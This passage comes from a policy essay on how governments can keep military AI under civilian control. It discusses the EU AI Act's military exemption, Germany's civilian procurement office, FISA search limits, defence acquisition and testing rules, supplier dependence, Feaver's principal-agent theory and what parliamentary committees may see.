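A later nuclear measure is a better precedent for software. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that soldiers who had a weapon could not arm it without a code from higher authority. A civilian office could hold the key to an encrypted AI model in the same way. But nobody has had to release a nuclear weapon for use since 1945, whereas planners may use a model all day, and an office that unlocked it every morning would soon do so without thinking. A lock would work better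 for dangerous functions that are rarely used, such as connecting a model to a weapon, than for the model as a whole.

### Europe's exclusion of military systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes civilian from military AI by purpose, without trying to keep the technology in civilian hands. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems to the extent that suppliers sell them, or anyone uses them, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act can therefore cover one use of the same code and exempt another.

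Recital 24, which guides the reading of that article, covers systems with more than one purpose. For example, a company might sell a program that ranks written reports by urgency, and a hospital might buy it to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The Act classes this kind of triage as high-risk. Once the relevant duties take effect, the company must manage the risks, document the system, make it keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it and override its rankings.

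An army buys the same program to rank reports of enemy activity. The Act does not govern how the army uses it, but under the recital the system still falls within the Act because the company has put it on the market for both military and civilian purposes. The company must therefore comply, and the army gets a product built to the civilian standard, logs included, although no authority under the Act can check what the army does with the logs.

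The army then retrains its copy on its own reports, and after a flood it lends that version to the hospital. Under the recital, the Act applies to a military system when someone uses it for another purpose, even temporarily. The hospital would have to make sure the retrained version complied, because the company's earlier work covered only the version before retraining. The police would have the same duty if the army lent them the program to rank suspects. On paper, this is a better rule than anything in the Posse Comitatus Act, because it covers the shared software even if no soldier takes part.

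Finally, the company could make a separate version solely for armies. That version would fall outside the Act, even if it shared almost all its code with the hospital's. A supplier that wants to avoid the paperwork therefore has a reason to split its product, but the army might then miss a correction the company made for the hospital. General-purpose models add some uncertainty, because the Act gives their developers separate duties and the exclusion mentions only systems.

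The main difficulty is detecting when a military system has moved into civilian use. The civilian regulator cannot inspect the army, so it depends on the hospital or the police to disclose where the program came from. A government could also call a police operation a matter of national security. In a 2020 case about phone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that invoking national security is not enough by itself to exempt governments from EU law. It is unclear how far that reasoning limits the AI Act's broader national security exclusion.

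### Germany's civilian buyers

Germany's constitution separates the people who buy weapons from the people who use them. Article 87b of the Basic Law, which parliament added in 1956 as the country rearmed, creates a federal defence administration and makes it, rather than the armed forces, responsible for managing personnel and directly meeting the forces' material needs. The services explain what they need, and a civilian-led procurement office in Koblenz negotiates the contract, arranges the tests and accepts the product. Soldiers also work in the office, but as part of a civilian administration.

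The German rule makes it harder for a service to arm itself for a purpose that civilians have not approved. Argentina's services, by contrast, had their own arms factories before 1983. The German rule is also much harder to change than Argentina's decrees, because an amendment needs two-thirds of both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states. A minister can still change a lot within the rule, such as how much say the services have in choosing between products.

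For a tank, the line between development and use falls at delivery. The crew may drive it badly, but they cannot turn it into a different kind of machine. Users of AI, however, can retrain an image classifier on new pictures, connect a chatbot to another database or build an agent from an approved model, as soldiers of the US 101st Airborne Division helped to do. Each of these is partly use and partly development, and it can produce a capability that no civilian buyer considered.

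A strict reading of Article 87b would require all such changes to go back to the procurement office in Koblenz. That would be absurd when a soldier rewrites a chatbot instruction, and dangerous when a unit's drones stop working because the enemy has changed its jamming. But a loose reading would let units build what the office had refused to buy.

A workable boundary would probably let users write instructions and make minor adjustments, but require the civilian office to approve new model versions and new connections to weapons or sensitive data. To help enforce this, the office can sign each approved version with a cryptographic key, and the military's machines can be set to run only signed versions. The signature would not cover instructions or data that users supply later, and the armed forces could switch off the check because they administer their own machines. But switching it off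 would be a deliberate act, which is much easier to prohibit than a gradual change that nobody decided on.

### Separating uses, data and users

Supporters of legal separation can argue that it doesn't require separate software. The law treats hospitals and armies differently even though both use electricity. Legislators could specify what the armed forces may do with a system, which data they may put into it and who may have an account.

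The best evidence for this reply comes from surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which began long before the current AI models. Section 702 lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, collects the messages, and the FBI may search some of them. The collection includes Americans' messages because Americans write to foreigners. The rules allowed FBI staff to search for an American only if they expected to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

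For years the rule on use failed badly. A surveillance court opinion released in 2023 disclosed more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for people arrested at protests and donors to a congressional campaign. Part of the problem was that the software included the foreign intelligence data in searches by default.

The FBI then changed the system so that staff had to choose to include the data, and required them to write down a reason before viewing the results of a search for an American. Such searches fell from about 3 million in 2021 to about 119,000 in 2022, by the government's count. The drop overstates the effect, because one investigation into foreign hackers accounted for about 1.9 million of the 2021 searches. Even without those, the number fell by roughly nine-tenths. The law had already separated the uses, but most of the improvement came when the software required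 staff to opt in and give a reason.

Rules on data can work similarly. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden that its system sorted location data as it arrived and put points inside the United States in a separate database. Staff needed permission from several offices to search that database, and had received permission five times in two and a half years. Under a comparable limit in Milei's decree, Argentina's forces may monitor only radio and other electromagnetic signals from the weapons of actual or potential aggressors in peacetime.

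It is harder to separate roles by restricting data once someone has trained a model on that data. The same Argentine decree lets the secretariat of the National Defence Council request information from any public body, and requires it to return classified information when the work is finished. That makes sense for documents, but if the secretariat had trained a model on them, returning them would not remove what the model had learned. The only reliable way to remove it would be to retrain the model without those documents. A rule on data therefore has to apply before training, when officials decide which data to include.

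Limits on who may use a system are the easiest to enforce, since the system can block unauthorized logins. They are also easy to drop, as when the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands. That change was within one service, but an administrator could add a police agency just as easily. A statute that named the permitted agencies would at least require the government to get Congress's approval before adding another.

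None of these limits stops an authorised analyst from searching permitted data and giving a false reason. A log will show the search and the stated purpose, but a reviewer would have to notice that they do not match.

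## Can procurement rules govern software that keeps changing?

A reviewer can compare a search with its stated purpose only if the software keeps a log, and the armed forces have to ask for that log when they buy it. Much of what overseers can later see, test or switch off depends on choices made during procurement. But officials designed most procurement rules for tanks and aircraft, which change little after delivery, whereas a supplier may replace an AI model several times a year.

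In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) examine how states are dealing with this mismatch. Drawing on public documents, interviews with officials and a closed workshop, they find that governments are looking for ways to buy faster. It is much harder to establish how those governments keep their promises about responsible AI while doing so.

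### Buying faster

The F-35 fighter went from concept in the mid-1990s to first delivery in 2011. Representatives of Palantir and of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, told a British parliamentary committee that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. Both companies would benefit from shorter procedures, but military procurement does move much more slowly than AI development. In Ukraine, an advantage from new AI can disappear within months because the enemy finds a countermeasure.

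Ukraine has gone furthest of the three countries in the SIPRI study. Through Brave1, a state programme founded in 2023, military units can buy directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones. Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but little is public about how the review works. The digital ministry has said it does not intend to propose any regulation of AI in defence.

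The United States gave its Replicator drone programme 18 to 24 months to field thousands of systems. The programme used open calls for commercial technology, which avoid the lengthy federal purchasing regulations. In 2024 Britain limited equipment programmes to five years and digital ones to three. British forces are supposed to receive a basic version early and improve it with experience.

Goussac and Boulanin think faster buying and legal compliance can support each other. Officials who talk to suppliers early can ask whether a task needs AI at all. When a product arrives in stages, each stage is a chance to settle who is responsible for approving it. This is plausible, but only if officials use those chances. Goussac and Boulanin acknowledge that suppliers could also use early talks to shape what the military asks for.

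### Turning legal duties into contract terms

The main international legal duty affecting procurement comes from Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy. The protocol does not define "new" or "weapon", so a state could argue that targeting software is not a weapon, or that an updated model is not new.

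A contract can settle some of this in advance by obliging the supplier to hand over the documents that government lawyers need and by providing for further legal assessments as the software changes. Goussac and Boulanin also want governments to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test methods. Nobody can enforce a promise that a system will be "reliable" unless the contract defines the word in terms a tester can check, such as mistaking no more than one ambulance in 1,000 for a military vehicle, by day and by night.

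### From the stated need to the plan

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) uses a hypothetical targeting system to test whether the Pentagon's acquisition rules could handle one. The system combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals, and recommends targets to a person who decides. It has to run near the front, often without a connection. With this example, we can ask who could stop the system at each stage of its life, and what they would know.

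A military command begins a purchase by writing a statement of what it needs, which the officials who approve new programmes can reject. The main danger is that the statement is too vague. If the command asks for software that "speeds up targeting", almost any later use will fit. A reviewer can tell when the task has changed if the command instead asks for software that finds missile launchers in one region for analysts to check.

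Suppliers may also influence the statement. Toh and Ayoub report that in 2025 the Army commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise it on AI. The Army says they will not be involved in its contracts, but advice about what the Army needs could still help the companies that sell to it.

The tender turns the need into requirements that companies can bid on. A contracting officer can refuse to issue it, and lawyers and testers can object if they see the draft. Failing to define a measure at this stage can be expensive. In 2021 the US Army awarded Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. A year later the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable using them. In 2023 a congressman revealed that most soldiers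 who tried the headset had reported at least one physical impairment. By then the programme had cost about $1.5 billion.

In the United States, most custom military software follows the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of rules from 2020 that lets programmes deliver software in small, frequent releases. Before development starts, the programme team writes plans for buying, testing, securing and supporting the software. A senior official called the decision authority reads these plans and can block the programme.

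Lugo and Davis worked through this planning phase on paper for their targeting system and for a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. They asked whether the rules specified what the team should write down, who was responsible and what should trigger a decision. They rated guidance "explicit" if it gave direct instructions, "partial" if it was relevant but too general to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was none.

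| Concern | Rating for the targeting system | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | Much of the detail on AI is in separate guidance, which the team has to find for itself |
| Data and rights | Partial | Where training data came from, how good the labels are, and what the government needs for retraining |
| Security and traceability | Partial | Which data, model and settings produced each release |
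| Support after delivery | Partial | How far performance may fall before someone must retrain or reapprove the model |
| Human oversight | Partial | What the team must show about human control before development starts |

The same rules were generally good enough for the flight planner, so the gaps come from the AI rather than from software in general.

The result on human oversight is the most worrying. The Pentagon's ethical principles, a 2021 memo and a 2022 strategy all deal with human control of AI, but the pathway requires no oversight plan and no review of whether an operator can override the software. A decision authority could therefore approve a complete set of documents without learning how an operator would reject a bad recommendation.

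These ratings are one person's judgement, because the only one of the two authors who had worked in defence procurement did all the coding. The study also examines only the plans, and a good team may fill the gaps in them, though the GAO's interviews with project officials suggest that teams do not always do so. The ratings may still be too generous. The one for support after delivery relies partly on a 2025 White House memo about buying AI, which does not apply to AI bought for national security systems, and a targeting system is surely one of those.

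Lugo and Davis recommend a separate route for AI within the pathway, with an annex on data and written triggers for retraining, rollback and reapproval. This would take fairly little work because much of the guidance already exists, but it could become one more form to fill in. A decision authority would learn more from watching an operator override the system than from reading that an override is possible.

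### Britain and Japan

Britain and Japan have both tried to tie their principles to particular people or decisions. In November 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive that requires "ambitious, safe and responsible" practices in all defence projects that include AI. Each of the ministry's commands and other main organisations has since named a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that the organisation has the right processes.

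In June 2025, Japan's Ministry of Defense published a guideline on research and development of defence equipment that contains AI. Officials first classify a project as high-risk or low-risk, according to how the AI affects the use of destructive force. A high-risk project needs a legal and policy review, which it fails if the equipment could not comply with international law or would be a fully autonomous lethal weapon. A technical review then covers matters such as human responsibility, bias and safety.

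Japan's guideline comes closer to filling the gap that Lugo and Davis found, because it requires high-risk projects to pass a review before they continue. But because it is a guideline on research and development, it may not cover ready-made commercial software. Britain's directive applies to any project with AI, whoever developed it, but appointing a senior officer does not create a point at which that officer can reject a project. Goussac and Boulanin add that Britain's faster procurement model lacks guidance on how officials should apply the commitment to responsible AI.

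Each ministry could borrow from the other's policy. Britain could give its senior officers a veto at fixed reviews, and Japan could extend its reviews to purchased software and major updates. But both documents, like Directive 3000.09, are only ministry policy.

### What the contract has to contain

The contracting officer negotiates the terms and can refuse to sign. The government has the most bargaining power before signing, because the supplier does not yet have the money. The government will probably have to pay extra later for anything it forgets to ask for.

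For the targeting system, the government first needs the right to test the model with examples that the supplier has never seen. Otherwise the supplier can tune the model to the test, perhaps without meaning to. Toh and Ayoub describe a 2022 review in which the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, found that contractors tended to leave even basic details of their algorithms out of its questionnaires. The Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check, and depended on suppliers to monitor themselves.

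The government also needs the labelled training images and the right to give them to another company. Without them, it may be unable to retrain the model when the enemy changes its vehicles. Ownership of the model is harder to get. A company that has spent billions on a general-purpose model is unlikely to give up ownership for one contract, though it may agree to keep a fixed copy on government servers. The F-35 shows the risk of leaving such questions until later. The Pentagon delegated maintenance to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, early in the programme, which has made it difficult to oversee repairs and control costs.

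The contract should require one log of what the system recommended and what the operator did, and a second log of the data, model and settings that went into each release. Investigators need both to tell whether a bad strike happened because the operator was careless, the data were out of date or someone had tampered with the model. Lugo and Davis found that the rules do not clearly require the second log.

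Hegseth has ordered officials to buy software by default through two routes that make such terms easier to omit. Commercial Solutions Openings treat everything bought through them as a commercial product. Other Transactions are agreements that Congress has exempted from many of the usual purchasing rules and that can let suppliers keep more of the intellectual property. Spending on Other Transactions rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO figures that Toh and Ayoub cite.

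This flexibility can also help the government. The parties can negotiate almost anything, so a determined official could get better terms than the standard ones. But an official under orders to hurry has little reason to hold out for them.

Toh and Ayoub see another loophole in the pricing rules. A 1962 law makes contractors certify their cost data when there is too little competition. Congress has raised the threshold to $10 million per contract and exempted commercial products, including those merely "of a type" that the public uses. The Pentagon has applied the exemption to licences for the Maven Smart System, although few private customers need software that handles classified information. Critics of the 1962 law reply that its paperwork keeps new companies out of the market, which would also be bad for competition. Still, a ministry that does not know a supplier's costs will find it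 harder to judge whether to switch.

### Testing and acceptance

After delivery, testers try the system in realistic conditions and write a report. The official in charge of the programme then accepts the system, rejects it or limits its use. A common mistake is to test in conditions that resemble the training data too closely. As Toh and Ayoub note, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's target-recognition software correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 per cent in snow; soldiers were right 84 per cent of the time. Newer models are probably much better, but testing only in summer would still miss a problem with snow.

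Tests also have to include the crew. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft. After one incident, the Army told crews to keep their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire without a deliberate human step. A document could truthfully have described this system as having a human in control. But an officer later ordered launchers back to "ready", intending only to prepare, and the system automatically fired at another friendly aircraft. The officer either did not know what the order would do or forgot under pressure. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) recounts the case in an April 2026 paper.

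The Pentagon's usual nine-level scale of technical maturity can miss both problems. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI model can reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. They would add five requirements before fielding: a system would have to follow its commanders' intentions and the law, perform reliably in tests, and have continuing oversight, suitable data and trained users. They concede that the testing might take thousands of simulated missions and slow deployment.

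The official who accepts a system is usually under pressure to deliver it, so somebody independent should check the tests. At the Pentagon, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation does this. It approves operational test plans for major programmes and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo that limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half of the 94 staff it had before, not counting contractors. The memo also ended the office's contractor support. The Pentagon said that the office duplicated other work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

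Toh and Ayoub report that the office oversees 268 weapons systems. That is almost six per person at its new size, compared with fewer than three before if the list was equally long. The services still run their own tests, but fewer people outside the services can now notice when a test was too easy. Software that changes every few months also needs more of their time than a ship that changes every few years.

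Britain is trying to make independent checks cheaper. In November 2025 it began a pilot called the AI Model Arena, which compares models against Ministry of Defence benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. A shared test like this can eliminate weak models early, but it cannot show how a particular crew will use a particular system.

### Certification before the contract

ARI proposes that Congress require AI systems to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a "model card" that describes the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which the model has passed tests, its known failures, and the uses for which the system is not certified. The list of uncertified uses may be the most valuable part, because an official who wanted to move software from video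 analysis to targeting would have to contradict a document that Congress could read.

The main objection is that delay denies troops useful tools, and in a war soldiers could die before a good system is certified. Those tools, as ARI itself describes them, include software that sorts more data than people can, gives commanders information sooner and keeps drones working when the enemy jams their radio links.

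How serious this is depends on how long certification takes, and ARI doesn't give a timetable or say who would issue the certificates. If a supplier released a new version every 90 days and each certificate took 60 days, the forces would have the newest version for only 30 days out of every 90. If certification took more than 90 days, they would never have the newest version. Either way, the Pentagon would miss its target of getting new models to the forces within 30 days.

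While an update awaits certification, the forces could keep using the previous version, so they would go without only the update's improvements. Those are usually small, but they can be large if the enemy has just learned to defeat the old version. Troops waiting for an entirely new system have no earlier version to use, but its certification could run alongside the security approval it needs anyway.

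Certification before award also suits a commercial model better than the targeting system. Testers can examine a commercial model before the contract is awarded, but the contract pays for the targeting system's development, so that system would have to be certified later, before fielding. The explainability standard is a problem for both, since nobody can fully explain why a large neural network produced a particular output. Applied strictly, the standard would exclude most modern AI. Small companies might also be unable to afford certification, which would strengthen the large suppliers.

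Congress could deal with much of this by certifying a system for a named use. Office software would need only a short check, while targeting software would need the full process. In an emergency, commanders could field an uncertified system for a fixed period, provided Congress was told about each case. With these exceptions, delay no longer seems enough reason to reject certification for targeting software, where an undiscovered fault can kill the wrong people.

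### Use and updates

Once the system is in use, an operator can reject a recommendation and a commander can stop relying on the software. They see its output and perhaps the model card, while the programme office sees the logs. Performance can fall when the season changes or the enemy disguises its vehicles, even if nobody modifies the software. Maven's image recognition was trained on pictures of the Middle East, and ARI reports that it was of little use in Ukraine in 2022 until the training data included satellite images from there.

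Someone therefore has to compare a sample of recommendations with what was actually at the location. The programme also needs a written threshold for suspending the system. Lugo and Davis found no standard for this in the rules.

An update arrives as a new version of the model with notes on what changed. The programme office can refuse to install it if the contract guarantees advance notice and the right to keep the old version. Lugo and Davis warn that teams may treat a major change to a model as an ordinary software update and skip the necessary checks. They collected the rules in November 2025, and the risk has probably grown since because the January strategy's 30-day target leaves less time to examine each version.

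A quick check of overall accuracy can miss an increase in dangerous mistakes. Suppose the test set contains 900 pictures of military vehicles and 100 of ambulances. The old model gets 810 of the military vehicles and 95 of the ambulances right, so its overall accuracy is 90.5 per cent. The new model gets 873 and 80 right, which raises its accuracy to 95.3 per cent but also raises the number of ambulances it gets wrong from five to 20. A useful update review therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of mistake that could kill civilians.

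The contract could require a new review whenever the supplier retrains or replaces the model. The same should apply when someone connects a new source of data, adds a new type of target or moves the system to a new region. For smaller changes, such as a faster map display, rerunning the earlier tests automatically would usually be enough. The supplier will know first about a retrained model, but military users will often make the other changes themselves, so the contract should require both to report changes.

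Troops also need to be able to return to the previous version if an update fails. Someone has to keep that version, its settings and compatible data, and practise restoring them. An old version cannot stay in use forever, because the supplier will eventually stop fixing its security flaws.

### Replacing a supplier and retiring the system

A government may want to drop a supplier, or a supplier may withdraw. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows how suddenly this can happen. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, suggest asking in advance whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

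Wei and Shu argue that the state should own the software that assigns tasks, applies rules, keeps logs and authorises action. Commercial models would be parts that it could swap. They are promoting their own framework and offer no experiment to support it. The idea is still sensible, because a ministry that can change models does not have to accept every supplier's terms or every update.

The platform around a model is much harder to replace than the model itself. In 2025 the Army combined 75 contracts with Palantir into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Toh and Ayoub report that Anthropic provided its model to the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems, and that the drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI rely on Palantir for key components. So a contract that goes to a new company may still increase the Pentagon's dependence on an established one.

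A company's defence revenue does not measure how much the Pentagon depends on it. Palantir earned $903 million from defence contracts in fiscal 2025, compared with $76 billion for Lockheed Martin. But if one company's product holds the data connections, user accounts and logs, the Pentagon could change AI models every month and still be unable to replace that company.

To keep the option of switching suppliers, a ministry can require each supplier to export data and logs in a format that competitors can read, and to help with the handover. It can also run a second model on a sample of the same work. This costs money and adds testing, since a replacement model makes different mistakes and needs its own review. The expense seems justified for targeting but not for drafting memos.

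Eventually the programme office has to retire the system, using a list of every place it runs. The likely failure is that a unit keeps its copy because it still seems to work, even though nobody has checked it against current data for a long time. If the approval had an expiry date, an official would have to decide whether to renew it. The software should not stop in the middle of an operation, so it would have to warn users well in advance and let a commander extend the approval briefly, with a record of who did so and why.

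## Can ministers and legislators supervise military AI?

A record of who extended an approval, and why, is useful only if somebody outside the unit reads it and can act on it. In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver examines when such supervision changes what armed forces do. He treats civil-military relations as delegation, much like that between an employer and an employee. Civilians are the "principal", who gives orders to the "agent", the armed forces, who carry them out and usually know more about the work.

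Feaver says an agent is "working" when it does what the principal wants and "shirking" when it does not. *Agency Theory*, an article on how Feaver's ideas apply in Africa, explains that officers who shirk in this sense may be energetically pursuing goals that civilians did not choose. Feaver assumes that officers value honour, overwhelming superiority in battle, policies that do not risk their lives needlessly, and as much autonomy as possible. Software that finds targets faster offers them some of that superiority, so even loyal officers may want to use it more freely than a minister intends.

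### Detection and punishment

In the simplest version of this model, an agent obeys an order when

gain from evading it < chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose a minister orders analysts to confirm from recent data that each recommended target is still military. Skipping a check saves the commander time worth 10, in arbitrary units, and the penalty for each skipped check that is detected is 100. The commander will obey as long as the chance of detection is above 10 per cent. If the unit strikes 100 targets a day and auditors examine 20 of them, the chance of detecting a skipped check is 20 per cent. The expected penalty is then 20, which is more than the 10 saved by skipping the check.

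New software then raises the pace to 500 targets a day, while the auditors still examine 20. The chance of detection falls to 4 per cent and the expected penalty to 4. The commander is now better off skipping the check, even though the minister's order is the same and the commander is no less loyal.

But the software could also record whether an analyst opened the recent data and flag every approval where nobody did. If this caught 90 per cent of the skipped checks, the expected penalty would be 90, no matter how many targets the unit struck.

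Feaver adds that civilians do not always punish what they detect. If the minister punishes one detected case in five, the expected penalty is 90 per cent × 20 per cent × 100, or 18, which is still enough to deter the commander from skipping the check. If the minister punishes one in ten, the expected penalty is 9, and the commander will skip the check even though the records are excellent.

Civilians often have political reasons not to punish insubordinate officers. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) examines two clear cases of insubordination. President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War, but President Clinton kept Colin Powell as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff after Powell blocked his plan to let gay people serve openly. In a weaker democracy, punishment can also provoke a revolt, as President Raúl Alfonsín found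 in Argentina.

AI makes it harder to decide whom to punish. A penalty does not deter software, so it has to fall on the person who approved the system or acted on its recommendation. That person may not be criminally liable. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, cite a 2004 appeal at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in which the judges held that a commander who knew of some risk was not liable unless he had information that put him on notice of crimes. The International Criminal Court's statute is broader and covers commanders who "should have known", but fast software may give no warning before it causes harm. A minister can more easily remove a commander for skipping a required check, because that does not require proof of a war crime.

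### Does AI make evasion easier to detect?

An article in Just Security warns that faster targeting leaves less time for human review and for assessing civilian casualties. Maven's developers have reduced the time it takes to synchronise targeting in the Middle East, according to Stanley's (2026) written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) expects that people will be unable to supervise everything AI does and will have to trust it. CNAS adds that an AI system might select information that confirms what analysts already believe. An overseer who saw the analyst and the software agree would then have little reason to look further.

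It can also be hard to find out why a system made a recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that small changes in the inputs of a statistical AI system can produce very different outputs. Investigators may be unable to reconstruct a particular recommendation later, as Military Times reported. An article from INSS at the US National Defense University discusses a proposed remedy, a database that keeps an unalterable and explainable "chain of thought" for whatever an AI agent does. Engineers can make such a record very hard to alter, but the explanation in it is less dependable, because the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its output. Overseers can put more trust in records of which data the system used, how old the data were and what the operator did next.

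Logs of facts such as how long a staff officer considered a target could make supervision much cheaper. Before computers, a minister who wanted to know this would have needed an observer in the room. The Ashbrook Center notes that the more monitoring costs, the less intrusive it is likely to be.

Officers may respond to closer monitoring by bargaining. In *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, Coletta and Feaver (2006) compared limited uses of force from different technological eras. They expect officers who see their autonomy disappear to bargain more over the resources a president commits to a crisis. A commander who can no longer skip a check unnoticed might similarly ask for more analysts before accepting a mission. That would be an improvement, because a minister could refuse the request, which isn't possible when a commander skips the check in secret.

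Whether AI hides evasion or exposes it therefore depends mostly on decisions made before the system is used. The contract has to require logs, and someone outside the unit has to hold a copy so that the people under supervision can't delete the evidence. The overseer also needs enough staff and the right clearances to read the logs.

Secrecy matters because civilians rely partly on outsiders for information. Feaver distinguishes "police patrols", audits and inspections that civilians start themselves, from "fire alarms", third parties such as journalists and think tanks who notice and report trouble. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the September hearing that information about military AI has often come from investigative reporting and whistleblowers, not from governments. Relying on outsiders requires little from the government, but their reports usually come after the harm has happened.

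### Is a civilian minister enough?

On 22 November 2025 President Javier Milei announced that Lieutenant General Carlos Presti, the head of the army, would become Argentina's defence minister. Every defence minister since December 1983 had been a civilian (Buenos Aires Times, *Milei puts military back in charge of defence*, 2025). Milei's office said it wanted to end the "demonization" of the armed forces and hoped later governments would continue the practice.

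Agustín Rossi, a Peronist who had twice been defence minister, called Presti's appointment a setback for civilian leadership and objected that the armed forces would now take part in the political management of their own institution. Oscar Aguad, defence minister under the conservative Mauricio Macri, also objected. He said that the law keeps serving officers out of politics and that Presti should retire to avoid confusion.

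Presti instead asked to go on leave, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei's new defense minister has stirred human rights groups and the army*. It cites a journalist's reading of the rules, under which officers in government posts unconnected with the armed forces can take at most six months' leave and must then retire or return to duty. The minister's supporters replied that the rule did not apply, because the defence ministry is directly connected with military activity. But the Buenos Aires Times reported that he would have to give up his rank.

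Critics also noted that Presti's late father was accused of crimes as a regimental commander under the dictatorship but never stood trial, and that Presti had not spoken publicly about the accusations. Another former minister, Julio Martínez, warned against judging people by their surnames. He seems right, and the objection to a serving general does not depend on his family.

In Feaver's terms, a general who becomes minister is the principal and still partly the agent. He probably knows better than most civilians what a military report leaves out, so he may detect more. But he would be supervising his colleagues and reviewing decisions he made as head of the army, and an officer on leave may have to work under those colleagues again. Presti's appointment also disrupted the forces. It put him above the other service chiefs and the head of the joint staff, his former superior, and Milei replaced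 all of them except the head of the air force.

American law deals with the problem by barring recently retired officers from becoming defence secretary unless Congress makes an exception, as it did for James Mattis in 2017 and Lloyd Austin in 2021. The rule at least requires Congress to agree that each case is exceptional.

A civilian minister is not enough to ensure strict controls on military AI. Hegseth is a civilian, and he has loosened the controls more than his officers have. A minister who wants to keep them strict also needs independent advice. *Agency Theory* compares the civilian to a car owner who must ask the mechanic which repairs the car needs. With AI, the minister depends on officers who want the system and a supplier who wants to sell it. Spain's ministry had civilian specialists who had studied defence for years, whereas Menem's officials often left the use of their legal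 powers to officers.

### Do civilians make armed forces more effective?

Kenkel and Jenne (2025), in *Binding militaries to democratic concepts*, argue that armed forces become less effective when civilians leave defence policy to them. They reason that officers who assess threats by themselves tend to choose threats that suit their existing roles, and the forces then prepare for the wrong tasks. Many officers would disagree and say that civilian involvement makes them worse at their job, as Huntington feared.

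Kenkel and Jenne compare Brazil and Chile, which both returned to democracy after military rule but then diverged. They measure civilian involvement by looking at who helped draft the main defence documents and by analysing whether the language of those documents reflects the elected government's preferences. They use the second measure to detect cases where civilians sat on a committee but had no influence.

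Kenkel and Jenne find that civilian leaders in Brazil rely on the armed forces to assess threats. The forces still hold dated anticommunist views and have focused on enemies at home, so their doctrine is poorly suited to external threats. In Chile, civilians have set a broader and more current security agenda, which the armed forces have gradually adopted. Kenkel and Jenne conclude that civilian involvement is necessary for effectiveness but does not guarantee it.

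The study's measure of effectiveness weakens this conclusion. It is based on the quality of strategic planning, including regular consultation between officers and civilian leaders, rather than on results in combat or exercises. Civilian involvement is therefore partly built into the result it is supposed to explain. A comparison of two countries also cannot rule out other causes. The study gives good reasons to think that officers left alone may plan for outdated threats, but it is weaker evidence that civilians make armies fight better.

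Kenkel and Jenne also separate technical knowledge of military affairs, which civilians often lack, from an understanding of what a country needs protection from, which they can still contribute. A minister can decide which groups a targeting system may treat as hostile, or how much harm to civilians is acceptable, without knowing how a neural network works. Engineers and officers build such decisions into the software or the rules for its use. At the September hearing Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that if a system is built on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target, AI will not correct it. If civilians leave these choices to officers, software could apply an outdated idea of the enemy thousands of times.

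### What legislators may see

A defence minister is also an agent of the legislature, which funds the department and writes the laws it must follow. Legislators can supervise the minister only if they know what the forces are doing. Malik and colleagues use the laws governing oversight bodies in six democracies to compare what those bodies are allowed to see. The study covers offensive cyber systems that can act without a person approving each attack.

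| Body | Right to classified material | Obstacle to learning of a particular operation |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence committees | Yes | The law covers covert action, but not cyber operations run as ordinary military activity |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | The committee and the prime minister must both be satisfied that the operation is no longer under way |
| Australian joint committee on intelligence | Yes | The law excludes past, current and proposed operations |
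| French parliamentary delegation on intelligence | Yes | The law excludes ongoing operations and the government's instructions about them |
| German parliamentary control panel | The government must inform it, but can sometimes refuse | It supervises three intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| Indian Standing Committee on Defence | No | It has no legal right to classified briefings |

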